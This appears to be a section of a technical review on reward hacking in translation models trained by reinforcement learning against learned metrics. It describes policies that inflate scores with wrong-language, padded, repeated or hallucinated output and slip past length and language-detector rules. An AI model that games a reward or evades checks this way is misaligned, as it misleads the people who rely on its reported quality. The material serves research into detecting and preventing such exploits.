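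**Translations in the wrong language.** Multilingual encoders such as XLM-R give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, even in different languages. QE depends on this property to compare a translation with its source, but it also means the vectors contain little information about which language a sentence is in. *Pitfalls and Outlooks* replaced a system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian ones, and COMET-22's average fell only from 0.853 to 0.797, even though the metric had a Russian reference. Random fluent Russian sentences scored 0.463.

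A QE metric has less information than a reference-based one, because neither of its inputs shows which language the user requested. A Ukrainian translation of an English sentence gets the same score whether the user asked for Ukrainian or Russian. Even untranslated text can score highly. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) submitted unchanged German source sentences as their own English translations. COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, gave them an average score of 0.126, compared with 0.114 for human translations.

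Larger models still have this problem. In tests by Kim and colleagues, replacing the reference with an unrelated sentence in the right language lowered MetricX-24's score by 7.11 points, but replacing it with a translation into the wrong language lowered the score by only 0.78 points.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) reports that MetricX models use noticeably different score ranges for different languages when the errors are comparable. In GRPO, these differences cancel out as long as all the candidates for a sentence are in the same language. But a candidate in the wrong language could outscore those in the right language if the metric gives higher scores to its language.

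**Scores that measure how easily text is generated.** BARTScore averages the log-probability of each of the T tokens in an output:

score = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, source or reference)

Language models assign high probabilities to repeated text, so each repetition raises the average log-probability per token. If a 20-token translation averages −2 and 40 repeated tokens after it average −0.5, the whole output averages −1. He, Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on human German–English translations by repeating the last four tokens of each. BARTScore rose from −2.17 to −1.89 with 10 repetitions and to −1.65 with 30.

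Reversing the calculation, so that the metric measures how well the output predicts the reference, does not solve the problem. When Yan and colleagues trained against that version, the model learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. Metrics of this type also give higher scores to output from models similar to the ones they are built on. In summarisation, He, Zhang and colleagues found that evaluators built on BART scored summaries from BART models higher, and evaluators built on T5 did the same for T5 models. COMET and MetricX avoid this flaw because they predict a rating directly, but repetition can inflate the scores of some QE models in another way, if they treat the second copy as a reference.

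**Biases in the human ratings.** A metric also learns patterns from its ratings that have little to do with the translation it is scoring. Average DA scores at WMT range from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, partly because the competing systems were better in some directions than in others. *Pitfalls and Outlooks* includes an experiment in which COMET partly learned the typical score for Chinese. It gave a fixed set of Chinese translations an average of 0.789 after training without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese translations, and 0.751 after training without the highest-rated quarter.

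The insensitivity to numbers might also come from raters, if they tend to overlook wrong digits. Amrhein and Sennrich raise this possibility but did not test it. One of their results is weak evidence against it as the main explanation. The MQM version of COMET was trained on ratings from professional translators, yet it chose more than twice as many wrong numbers as the version trained on DA. The two versions may also differ in other ways, however, such as the amount of training data.

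New examples can help with the first of these origins, but a QE model cannot learn from ordinary ratings, however many there are, which language the user requested. Better ratings would not change what BARTScore measures either. It is less clear how much of this applies to the newest metrics, because the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly tested models released between 2022 and 2024. MetricX-25, whose training data include synthetic failures, may do better than MetricX-24, which Kim and colleagues examined.

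### Why agreement with human ratings does not rule them out

Metric developers usually report how well their scores correlate with human ratings of competition systems. Those systems rarely produce hotel reviews, empty lines or text in the wrong language, and a correlation doesn't measure how a metric scores outputs missing from the test set. Even wrong numbers are uncommon in ordinary system output. In Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment, translations from beam search, the usual generation method, matched the numbers in the source better than any metric's selections did.

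An exploit hardly affects a metric's correlation with human ratings, even when the test set contains it. For example, a metric might have a correlation of 0.50. If one translation in 1,000 is replaced with an exploit whose human rating is four standard deviations below average and whose metric score is three above, the correlation falls to 0.48, a drop that could easily be mistaken for noise. But if the exploit also starts as one in 1,000 of a model's outputs and always scores highest in RAFT with eight candidates, it makes up 40% of outputs after three rounds and 98% after four. It spreads because optimisation selects the translations with the highest scores instead of weighting them all equally, as correlation does.

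With real metrics too, correlation with human ratings can fail to show which version is safer to optimise. When Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET, its sensitivity to numbers and names changed considerably, but its average correlation with human ratings of whole systems stayed within 0.006 of the original. BLEU passed all the translation tests that He, Zhang and colleagues devised, but the neural metrics that failed some of them agreed better with human raters.

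A metric that correlates well with human judgements on one kind of text may correlate poorly on another, even for ordinary translations. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compares metrics with human judgements of 1,444 Chinese–English translations of social media posts. The correlation was 0.212 for CometKiwi and 0.055 for xCOMET. BERTScore's was −0.115, so the translations it scored higher were, on average, judged slightly worse.

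## Why a second metric can miss the damage

Human ratings are expensive, so in most tests of a countermeasure, researchers estimate true quality with a second automatic metric that they didn't use in training. If the second metric's score also improves, they conclude that the translations improved, but this metric may make the same mistakes as the first.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. A metric M normally computes its score from a source x, a system's output h(x) and a reference r:

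q = M(x, h(x), r)

Interference occurs when another metric M′ has influenced the output:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ may be M itself or a metric that shares its errors. It influences translations directly when it is used to choose among finished ones, as in MBR decoding, and indirectly when it is used to select training data or as the reward, which affects the system's weights.

A simple model shows how much error can carry over. Let Z₁ be the error of the metric used for optimisation and Z₂ the error of the evaluating metric, each in units of its own standard deviation. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is ρ, then

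E[ Z₂ | Z₁ = z ] = ρ · z

If the correlation between two metrics' errors is ρ = 0.6, optimisation that inflates the first metric by one standard deviation inflates the second by 0.6 standard deviations, even if quality has not changed. The second metric is an unbiased check only when ρ is zero. Researchers can't infer ρ from the correlation between the metrics' scores, which is high partly because both metrics respond to real quality. They need human ratings to estimate ρ, preferably ratings of optimised translations.

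### Selecting data and selecting translations

Pombal and colleagues first studied indirect interference, in which a metric used to select training data is also used to evaluate the model. They trained Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 translated sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and three others used the pairs that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. For English–Chinese, on each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. On CometKiwi, the CometKiwi-filtered model scored 72.99 and the xCOMET-filtered model 68.54. On the QE version of xCOMET, the xCOMET-filtered model scored 74.75 and the CometKiwi-filtered model 73.23. On most metrics, including BLEU, all three filtered models scored higher than the model trained on random data, which averaged 67.79 on CometKiwi. Filtering therefore probably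 helped, but these scores don't show which filter was best.

The disagreements were greater when a metric chose the translations directly. The researchers sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation, and applied MBR decoding. They compared the results with those from greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next token at each step and uses no metric.

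| English–Chinese decoding | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |

In ordinary comparisons, a COMET gain this large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. The CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved with COMET decoding, so a researcher who used either as the second metric would have reported that it confirmed the improvement. Only the BLEURT and word-overlap scores got worse. In the other three language directions, BLEURT agreed with the rest of the neural metrics, so only the word-overlap scores indicated a problem.

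Language models used as judges had the same problem. On Chinese–English, choosing translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Choosing with a second judge, InstructScore, gave similar results. Each judge also scored the translations chosen with the other slightly above the greedy translations.

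Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more than indirect interference, and their results matched that expectation. This may not hold for reinforcement learning, which they did not test. Their filtering experiment used the metric once, on existing translations, whereas a reward model scores the policy's own output in every round. The hotel review reported by Yan and colleagues came from indirect interference, and it was far worse than anything MBR could have picked from 20 candidates.

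### What happens to individual sentences

A minority of sentences caused most of the disagreement between COMET and chrF. For comparison, the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 with the 70-billion version, an improvement that involved no metric. After this change, the two scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET decoding, that share was about 63%, and in roughly 33% of sentences COMET improved but chrF did not. Sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

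BLEURT decoding distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, though less strongly. The distortion is easy to miss because the table shows COMET falling slightly. But chrF fell by more than four points, and based on the usual relationship between the two metrics, COMET should have fallen much further. A second metric can therefore be inflated even when its average has not risen.

Pombal and colleagues checked whether the pattern also held for human scores, using those from the 2024 WMT competition for English–Chinese. They compared GPT-4 and a Tower-v2 system that used COMET decoding against four systems that had not used COMET. Tower's advantage on COMET was larger than its advantage in human scores justified, as had also been the case with chrF. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 and Tower differ in more than their decoding.

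Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, provide a cleaner test because all their candidates came from one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 candidates per sentence in 14 language pairs. MBR decoding with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised xCOMET-XXL from 82.3 to 85.5 and the largest CometKiwi from 76.8 to 79.0, although neither was used for selection, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

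Raters then marked errors under the MQM protocol in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. Decoding with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding, but decoding with several metrics together did. The researchers suspect that single-metric decoding favours fluent but inaccurate translations, though they cite three earlier studies in which raters preferred metric-selected translations.

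### Why the errors are shared

Metrics can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same ratings. If raters overlooked a type of error, every metric trained on their scores will tend to miss it too. Metrics can also make the same mistakes because they start from the same pretrained encoder. If XLM-R barely represents a distinction, any metric built on it will have difficulty recovering that distinction. At least 12 of the 48 metrics in Lavie and colleagues' 2025 evaluation used XLM-R.

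Using a metric with a different encoder only partly solves the problem. MetricX-25 uses Gemma 3 instead of XLM-R, but its training ratings, from 2015 to 2023, cover the years used for COMET-22. Kovacs and colleagues found gains across metric families with an earlier version of MetricX, which suggests that a separate encoder does not make a metric independent.

### Competition rankings before and after human evaluation

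Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system in the 2025 WMT competition, was trained directly on metrics. It used GRPO with two rewards: xCOMET-XXL, and a score from DeepSeek V3 following the GEMBA grading prompt. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems automatically for most language pairs by averaging five scores, four of which were related to Shy's rewards: xCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL, and GEMBA run on two other language models. The fifth was MetricX-24.

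The combined score, AutoRank, runs from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems. The table compares Shy with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the raters judged best overall. They scored translations from 0 to 100.

| From English into | Shy, AutoRank | Shy, human score | Gemini, AutoRank | Gemini, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
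| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

Shy had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, but raters scored it highest among the machine systems in only one, English–Korean. The Egyptian Arabic result probably arose because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead.

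Kocmi and colleagues say only that training on metrics may explain the gap, and they saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. Among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, Shy was still the best in ten language pairs. The rankings also don't establish overoptimisation, because nobody rated the pre-GRPO version of Shy. GRPO might have improved the model by less than the metrics indicated, or made it worse.

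Lavie and colleagues looked at the same competition from the other side, by asking how well metrics agree with raters once metric-tuned systems are gone. They measured agreement by soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, let pₕ be the p-value of the hypothesis that people prefer the first system, and pₘ the p-value of the same hypothesis for the metric. The measure is the average over all pairs of

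1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

This measure equals 1 if the metric supports every human preference with the same confidence. The researchers recalculated it using only systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Without systems likely tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
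| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand, which reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so interference may account for most of its surprising advantage in ranking whole systems. The largest gain went to Sentinel-cand, a deliberately handicapped metric that sees neither source nor reference. Tuned systems may write in a style that trained metrics overrate whatever the source says. However, the smaller set of systems also differs in other ways, such as model size, which could explain part of the change.

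In 2025 the organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair. A good system that had not been tuned on metrics could miss human evaluation if tuned systems outscored it. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that the 2026 competition would drop this step and have people rate every system.

### Correcting the inflated score

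Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust, replaces the inflated score with a prediction from other metrics. It works in three steps:

1. Collect translations from systems that the interfering metric did not influence, and score them with that metric and several others.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the interfering metric's score from the others. The researchers used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each with a maximum depth of four.
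3. For the system under test, discard the interfering metric's actual score and use the predicted one.

If a system's COMET score is unusually inflated, the regression should predict a lower one, because it was fitted to the usual relationship between COMET and the other metrics. This method does not require human ratings. But the other metrics may be inflated too, and the method cannot remove an error that all of them share.

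The test used 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, where a Tower-v2 system with COMET decoding had ranked first in every pair on automatic metrics but not with human raters. MintAdjust predicted COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. Its soft pairwise accuracy over all comparisons involving Tower was 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. The gain was larger when Tower was compared with three strong language models, from 0.6775 to 0.6846. On those comparisons, chrF reached only 0.4556 and MetricX reached 0.6522, so switching from COMET to MetricX, a related metric, would not have improved accuracy.

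Other versions did better. The best used only reference-based metrics as inputs, was fitted on every available uninfluenced system, and reached 0.8656 over all comparisons. It was one of 18 versions tested on the same data, so some of its lead may be luck. No version that used only word-overlap metrics as inputs exceeded 0.6505.

MintAdjust would be easy to apply to a trained policy if the starting model's own translations could supply the data for step 2. It might not work, because reinforcement learning can produce outputs unlike any in those data. For now, MintAdjust is an easy way to improve an automatic evaluation, but it is too inaccurate on strong systems to replace human ratings.

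### More independent evidence

The word-overlap metrics chrF and BLEU share fewer errors with a neural reward, because few developers now optimise for them and neither was trained on human ratings. But they also give legitimate rewording lower scores, so the fall in chrF under COMET decoding might come from mistranslations, good paraphrases or both. In the earlier formula, ρ may even be negative, in which case chrF would understate a real improvement.

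These metrics also depend on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference first with pairs in which it ranked much lower. With the weaker references, chrF's agreement with raters was 0.152 lower and COMET-22's was 0.043 lower. For 2026, WMT planned to use references made from machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. These could favour systems similar to the ones that produced the translations. A large fall in chrF is best treated as a reason to read the translations.

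Among the language models used as judges, GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on whole systems in Lavie and colleagues' evaluation, but on single segments it scored 0.489 on their accuracy measure, below chrF's 0.554. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters outperform traditional neural metrics at ranking systems.

Judges can also be told which language the user requested, which helps them catch failures that QE metrics miss. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could identify translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100, using F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms. On English–Serbian, where some systems used the wrong script, Claude 4 scored 73%, COMET-22 42% and a second human rater 86%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose each metric's threshold on the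 same data used for the test.

A judge is independent only if it was not used to train the system. Several WMT participants used GEMBA as a reward. AutoRank used the GEMBA prompt with a different model, but the two versions may still share preferences. Pombal and colleagues also cite evidence that judges favour output from their own model family.

In the 2025 competition, human raters of English–Chinese translations spent an average of 96 seconds on each segment and made 396 judgements per system, which adds up to nearly 11 hours for one system in one language pair. At that rate, comparing four versions of a model in six language pairs would take about 250 hours.

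Ratings are also noisy. The correlation between raters who scored the same English–Chinese translations was only 0.23. Suppose that different raters' scores for the same translation have a standard deviation of 15 points. If two systems each receive one rating on each of 400 sentences, from different raters, the standard error of the difference is

15 · √2 / √400 ≈ 1.1 points

A difference of less than about 2 points could then easily be due to chance, and variation between sentences adds more uncertainty. Kovacs and colleagues reduced the noise by having the same rater score every translation of a given source, so a strict rater was equally strict with all systems.

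Collecting more ratings does not correct a bias that raters share. A researcher with translation experience re-examined part of the Serbian evaluation and found non-existent words that raters had not marked as errors. Other raters had marked every word as an error because the text was in the Latin script. Human ratings still have an advantage over any metric used in training, because the policy has not been optimised against those raters.

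### What a convincing test must include

- **The right comparisons.** The test should compare the starting model, a model trained on the unprotected reward and a model trained with the countermeasure. Without the second, nobody knows whether there was any overoptimisation to prevent.
- **Several points in training.** A countermeasure may only postpone the fall in quality.
- **Evaluation from outside the reward's family.** At least one metric should share neither the reward's encoder nor its training ratings. The results should include the share of sentences on which it disagrees with the reward.
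- **Blind human ratings.** Raters who know both languages should score all versions of each source text, without knowing which system produced them. A random sample measures average quality, and a separate sample of sentences on which the metrics disagree helps to find exploits.
- **Counts of specific failures.** Wrong languages, missing content, repetitions and altered numbers can be too rare to affect an average.
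- **A measure of the cost.** A penalty can stop an exploit and still make ordinary translations worse, so the test should report quality separately for sentences where the exploit never appeared.
- **More than one language pair.** At least one should have few human ratings, because the reward is likely to be least reliable there.

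## Penalising translations that break simple rules

A Chinese–English example from He and colleagues starts with what seems to be a heading about whisky. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84 on COMET-QE-DA, a QE metric trained on DA ratings. A version that added five pieces of advice on responsible drinking scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

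A simple program can catch both errors without judging quality, because one output is far too long and the other is in the wrong language. He and colleagues therefore left the metric unchanged and added a rule. A candidate y for the source x breaks the rule if

|y| / |x| < L, or |y| / |x| > U, or lang(y) ≠ the requested language

Lengths are in tokens. The limits L and U come from the length ratios in the translated training data for each language pair, and lang(y) is the output of a language detector. The rule also catches many outputs that repeat endlessly, because they are too long, and many that copy the source, because they are in the wrong language.

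The penalty for breaking the rule is in effect infinite. The paper's formula subtracts a penalty P from the reward and sets P to −∞, which would literally give every rule-breaking translation an infinite reward. He et al. clearly intend the reward to be −∞ instead. Because RAFT trains only on the best of eight candidates, a translation that breaks the rule can be selected only if all eight do.

### What the rule changed

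He and colleagues tested the rule in 12 settings, covering every combination of three QE metrics, two translation models and two groups of languages. The metrics were COMET-QE-DA; COMET-QE-MQM, which is the same model trained further on MQM data; and a version of UniTE that reads only the source and the translation. The translation models were Llama-2-7B, a general language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a model built to translate between 200 languages. The high-resource group paired English with Chinese and German. The low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech, and had a tenth as much translated text for the initial supervised training. After that training, Llama went through 10 rounds of RAFT and NLLB went through 20.

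The table gives BLEURT scores, averaged over the four translation directions in each group.

| Languages and model | Reward | Starting model | Plain RAFT | RAFT with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-DA | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| High-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-MQM | 67.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| High-resource, Llama | UniTE | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| High-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-DA | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
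| High-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-MQM | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| High-resource, NLLB | UniTE | 61.2 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Low-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-DA | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Low-resource, Llama | COMET-QE-MQM | 58.6 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Low-resource, Llama | UniTE | 58.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| Low-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-DA | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
| Low-resource, NLLB | COMET-QE-MQM | 59.4 | 51.9 | 65.6 |
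| Low-resource, NLLB | UniTE | 59.4 | 39.4 | 65.8 |

The rule improved on plain RAFT in 10 of the 12 settings, but the median improvement was only about 0.65 points. The three very large improvements were all for NLLB on the low-resource languages, where plain RAFT had made the model much worse than it was at the start.

In the low-resource NLLB run with COMET-QE-DA, plain RAFT cut BLEURT from 59.4 to 41.4 because the model often translated into the wrong language. chrF also fell, from 39.5 to 20.7. It dropped to about 10 in three of the four directions, while English–Ukrainian improved slightly. COMET, which misses this error just as its QE version does, rose from 71.2 to 73.6. With the rule, BLEURT reached 65.9 and chrF 49.8.

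In the matching Llama run, the rule made almost no difference. Plain RAFT raised BLEURT from 58.6 to 69.6, and RAFT with the rule raised it to 69.5. The Llama and NLLB runs used the same metric and languages, so the flaw in the metric alone did not determine whether training failed. The starting policy also mattered, perhaps because NLLB produced more translations in the wrong language for RAFT to reinforce.

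He and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on development data, so plain RAFT already benefited from a kind of early stopping. They may have chosen the checkpoint by COMET, since they would probably have picked one from before the 18-point loss if they had used BLEURT. A better choice of checkpoint would have made plain RAFT look less harmful. But in the most severe case BLEURT fell from the first round, so early stopping could at best have kept the starting model, whereas the rule produced a real gain.

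Professional translators also compared Llama trained with the rule against the starting model. On English–Chinese, they preferred the trained model for 24.1% of sentences and the starting model for 7.5%, with no preference for the rest, according to a poster by He and colleagues. On Chinese–English, the figures were 31.4% and 12.5%. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved translation, but we can't tell how much the rule contributed because the comparison left out plain RAFT. On English–Chinese, plain RAFT had a higher BLEURT score than RAFT with the rule for every metric and model, and translators might have liked it just as much. The translators did not rate translations for any of the low-resource languages, where the rule made the most difference.

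The procedure needed little data. On the low-resource languages, about 10,000 untranslated sentences improved Llama more than adding up to 3 million translated pairs, even after the researchers filtered those pairs for the same two errors. They suspect that the pairs, taken from the web, were of poor quality. However, the procedure depends on a good starting model, because RAFT can only select from what the policy already produces. Larger models gained more, and a model without pretraining did not benefit.

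### What an imperfect rule lets through

In the earlier RAFT calculation, an exploit that began in 1% of outputs reached 99% after three rounds. Suppose that a rule now catches nine in ten of these outputs and always misses the same kind, such as padded translations that stay just within the length limit. The undetected exploit starts at 0.1% of outputs. If m is the fraction that the rule misses, p the starting share and k the number of candidates, the share after t rounds is

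1 − (1 − mp)^(kᵗ)

The last column of the table shows a different case, in which the rule misses one in ten at random.

| Rounds of training | Exploit share, no rule | Rule always misses the same tenth | Rule misses a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 40.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.3% | 0.4% |

A rule that always misses the same tenth of cases (m = 0.1) delays the collapse by log(1/m) / log k rounds, which is about 1.1 here. Catching 99 in 100 would delay it by about 2.2 rounds. After one round, the exploit is rarer than at the start and the rule seems to have worked, but the rule cannot detect any of the remaining cases.

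Random misses are much less dangerous because the policy learns the exploit in general, and the rule catches nine-tenths of it again in the next round. The exploit's share shrinks as long as m · k is below 1. Real rules are closer to the first case. A length limit or a language detector gives the same result for the same text every time, so the policy can learn whichever variant passes.

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward and He and colleagues' rule in place, BLEURT rose throughout training, which lasted up to 20 rounds. Exploits that the rule missed must therefore have been much rarer than in the calculation, or scored lower relative to good translations. The high-resource NLLB run with UniTE may be an exception, because the model trained with the rule ended below the starting model. The researchers suspect errors unrelated to length or language.

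**Fluent hallucinations** are one such error, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not address them. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators examine 3,415 German–English translations that detectors had flagged or ranked as suspicious. The translators found 294 hallucinations, which are outputs detached from the source. In one, the source is a complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, but the output is "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." The output is in the right language and has 14 words to the source's 13, so no reasonable length rule would reject it.

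The reward may also miss such outputs. COMET-QE, from the same family as two of He and colleagues' rewards, missed almost all of the hallucinations that were completely unrelated to the source. A simple rule that counts repeated phrases worked better on repetitive hallucinations, finding 32 of 86 with no false alarms. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar penalty, which the developers of a released translation model added because models tended to repeat themselves late in reinforcement learning.

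Guerreiro and colleagues' best reference-free detector was the translation model's own average log-probability per token, which tends to be low for hallucinations. This would be hard to use as a rule during training because RAFT makes the selected translations more probable, so a hallucination selected in a few rounds would no longer have a low log-probability under the policy. Another option is a separate learned detector. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE, which estimates how similar the source and the translation are in meaning, and treats translations with scores beyond a threshold as hallucinations. Such a detector can catch errors that a length rule cannot, but a policy could exploit it because it is also a learned model.

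Simple rules can also miss less drastic errors. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a policy trained for semantic similarity learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. A language detector might flag the copying if there was enough of it, but a vague paraphrase can be of normal length and entirely in the requested language.

Wrong-language outputs can pass too, particularly when the requested language is rare. The detector He and colleagues used covers 75 languages, according to Lingua's *An accurate natural language detection library*, so it could not check all 101 languages in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) found in *CommonLID* that detectors with broader coverage are often unreliable. Most of the eight detectors they tested had F1 scores in the 60s on web text in 109 languages, even when each was scored only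 on the languages it supports. None exceeded 75% on all six test sets.

Translation models usually write cleaner text than the web contains, and the best detector reached 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences. A rule that checks the output language should therefore work well for common languages. For rare ones, the detector's mistakes are likely to be systematic, so a policy can learn to exploit them. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that detectors based on short character sequences can mistake a common language for a closely related rare one. A policy asked to translate into the rare language could therefore use the common one, which it probably writes better, and still pass the check.

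A language detector that returns one label for a whole text also misses mixed-language output, because it reports only the dominant language. *AdaMame* (2026) describes a model whose written reasoning switched languages substantially but still received a perfect score for language consistency. Checking each line and word separately catches such cases, though the language of short pieces of text is harder to identify.

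### Good translations that the rule rejects

The length limits set by He and colleagues are surprisingly strict. They chose L and U to cover the 50% most frequent length ratios in the training data. If this means half of the sentence pairs, as it appears to, half of the translations the model originally learned from would break the rule.

RAFT can tolerate many false rejections because it needs only one good candidate per sentence, but they weaken the selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight candidates is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four. The problem is worse for sentences whose natural translation is unusually short or long, because most good candidates would fail together and the rule might leave only a padded or shortened one.

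Some results suggest that the rule may have rejected good translations. On English–Chinese, adding it lowered BLEURT by 0.1 to 1.0 points in all six combinations of metric and model. In the three low-resource NLLB runs, it lowered BLEURT by 1.0 to 1.4 points on English–Ukrainian, the one direction that plain RAFT had not damaged. Another possible explanation is that the rule shifted training towards the directions it rescued, since each model learned four directions at once. Looser limits would probably reject fewer good translations, but they would also let the policy pad its output more.

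### Why a finite penalty behaves differently

Rejection suits RAFT because RAFT only has to identify the best candidate. Minimum risk training and GRPO use the size of every reward, and an infinite penalty would make the averages they rely on meaningless. They need a finite penalty, and its size affects training.

He and colleagues tried P = 1 with minimum risk training, using COMET-QE-MQM as the reward. Without the penalty, the reward rose while quality fell, and adding it still did not make training converge stably. They do not identify the cause, but the penalty may have been too small. In the whisky example, subtracting 1 from the padded translation's score leaves 4.60, still far above the correct translation's 2.84, and only a penalty above 2.76 would reverse the order. That example uses a different metric, so the comparison is only illustrative. Alternatively, the strict length limits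 may have penalised too many good translations.

One way to avoid choosing P is to replace the whole reward with a fixed low value, so that the metric's overrating of the output has no effect. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives repetitive or unbounded translations a total reward of −1. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes earlier work on summarisation that gave the same value to outputs that never reach an end marker. The fixed value must be lower than the scores of ordinary outputs, because otherwise the worst outputs could get a higher reward by breaking the rule.

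A very large penalty causes a different problem in GRPO. Suppose three English candidates score 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, and a fourth, wrongly written in German, scores 0.90. The table gives each candidate's advantage.

| Treatment of the German candidate | English, 0.80 | English, 0.82 | English, 0.84 | German, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0.00 | +1.60 |
| Subtract 0.05 | −1.43 | −0.39 | +0.65 | +1.17 |
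| Subtract 0.4 | +0.43 | +0.57 | +0.72 | −1.72 |
| Subtract 10 | +0.57 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Exclude from the group | −1.22 | 0.00 | +1.22 | none |

Subtracting 0.05 is too little, because training would still favour German, but subtracting 0.4 is enough. Subtracting 10 hardly discourages German more than subtracting 0.4 does, because a single outlier in a group of G candidates cannot have an advantage below −√(G − 1). But it almost erases the differences between the English candidates' advantages, so the policy learns very little from this group about which translation is best. This problem fades once few candidates break the rule, unless the rule keeps penalising good translations.

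In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to translate from English into Chinese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. Under GRPO, the model's readability score rose because it wrote more often in other languages, whose share of outputs went from 14.7% to 68.7%. With a large penalty for outputs that a detector identified as non-Chinese, the share was 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model to the starting one 33.2% of the time without the penalty and 71.5% with it.

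The 1.2% comes from the same detector that triggered the penalty, so it leaves out any failures the detector missed. The judge's preferences are better evidence that the penalty helped. Training still concentrated on the readability score, which now included the penalty and varied more than BLEURT. When the researchers scaled each reward separately to give both equal influence, the judge's preference rose slightly further, to 74.0%.

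Masking, which excludes rule-breaking translations from the update, keeps the differences between good translations but does little to discourage the exploit. If GRPO compares the remaining candidates only with one another, their advantages add up to zero, so the update moves probability among them without taking any from rule-breaking translations. RAFT's rejection discourages the exploit more, because fine-tuning on the winner makes it more probable and all other outputs less probable.

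Developers of reasoning models face the same choice when an answer exceeds the length limit. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports that masking over-long answers in PPO raised the reward of the answers that finished, while the share that did not finish approached 100%. However, a penalty may punish a sound answer for being long. *DAPO* (2025) therefore proposes a penalty that grows gradually with the excess length, which might also suit translations just outside a length limit.

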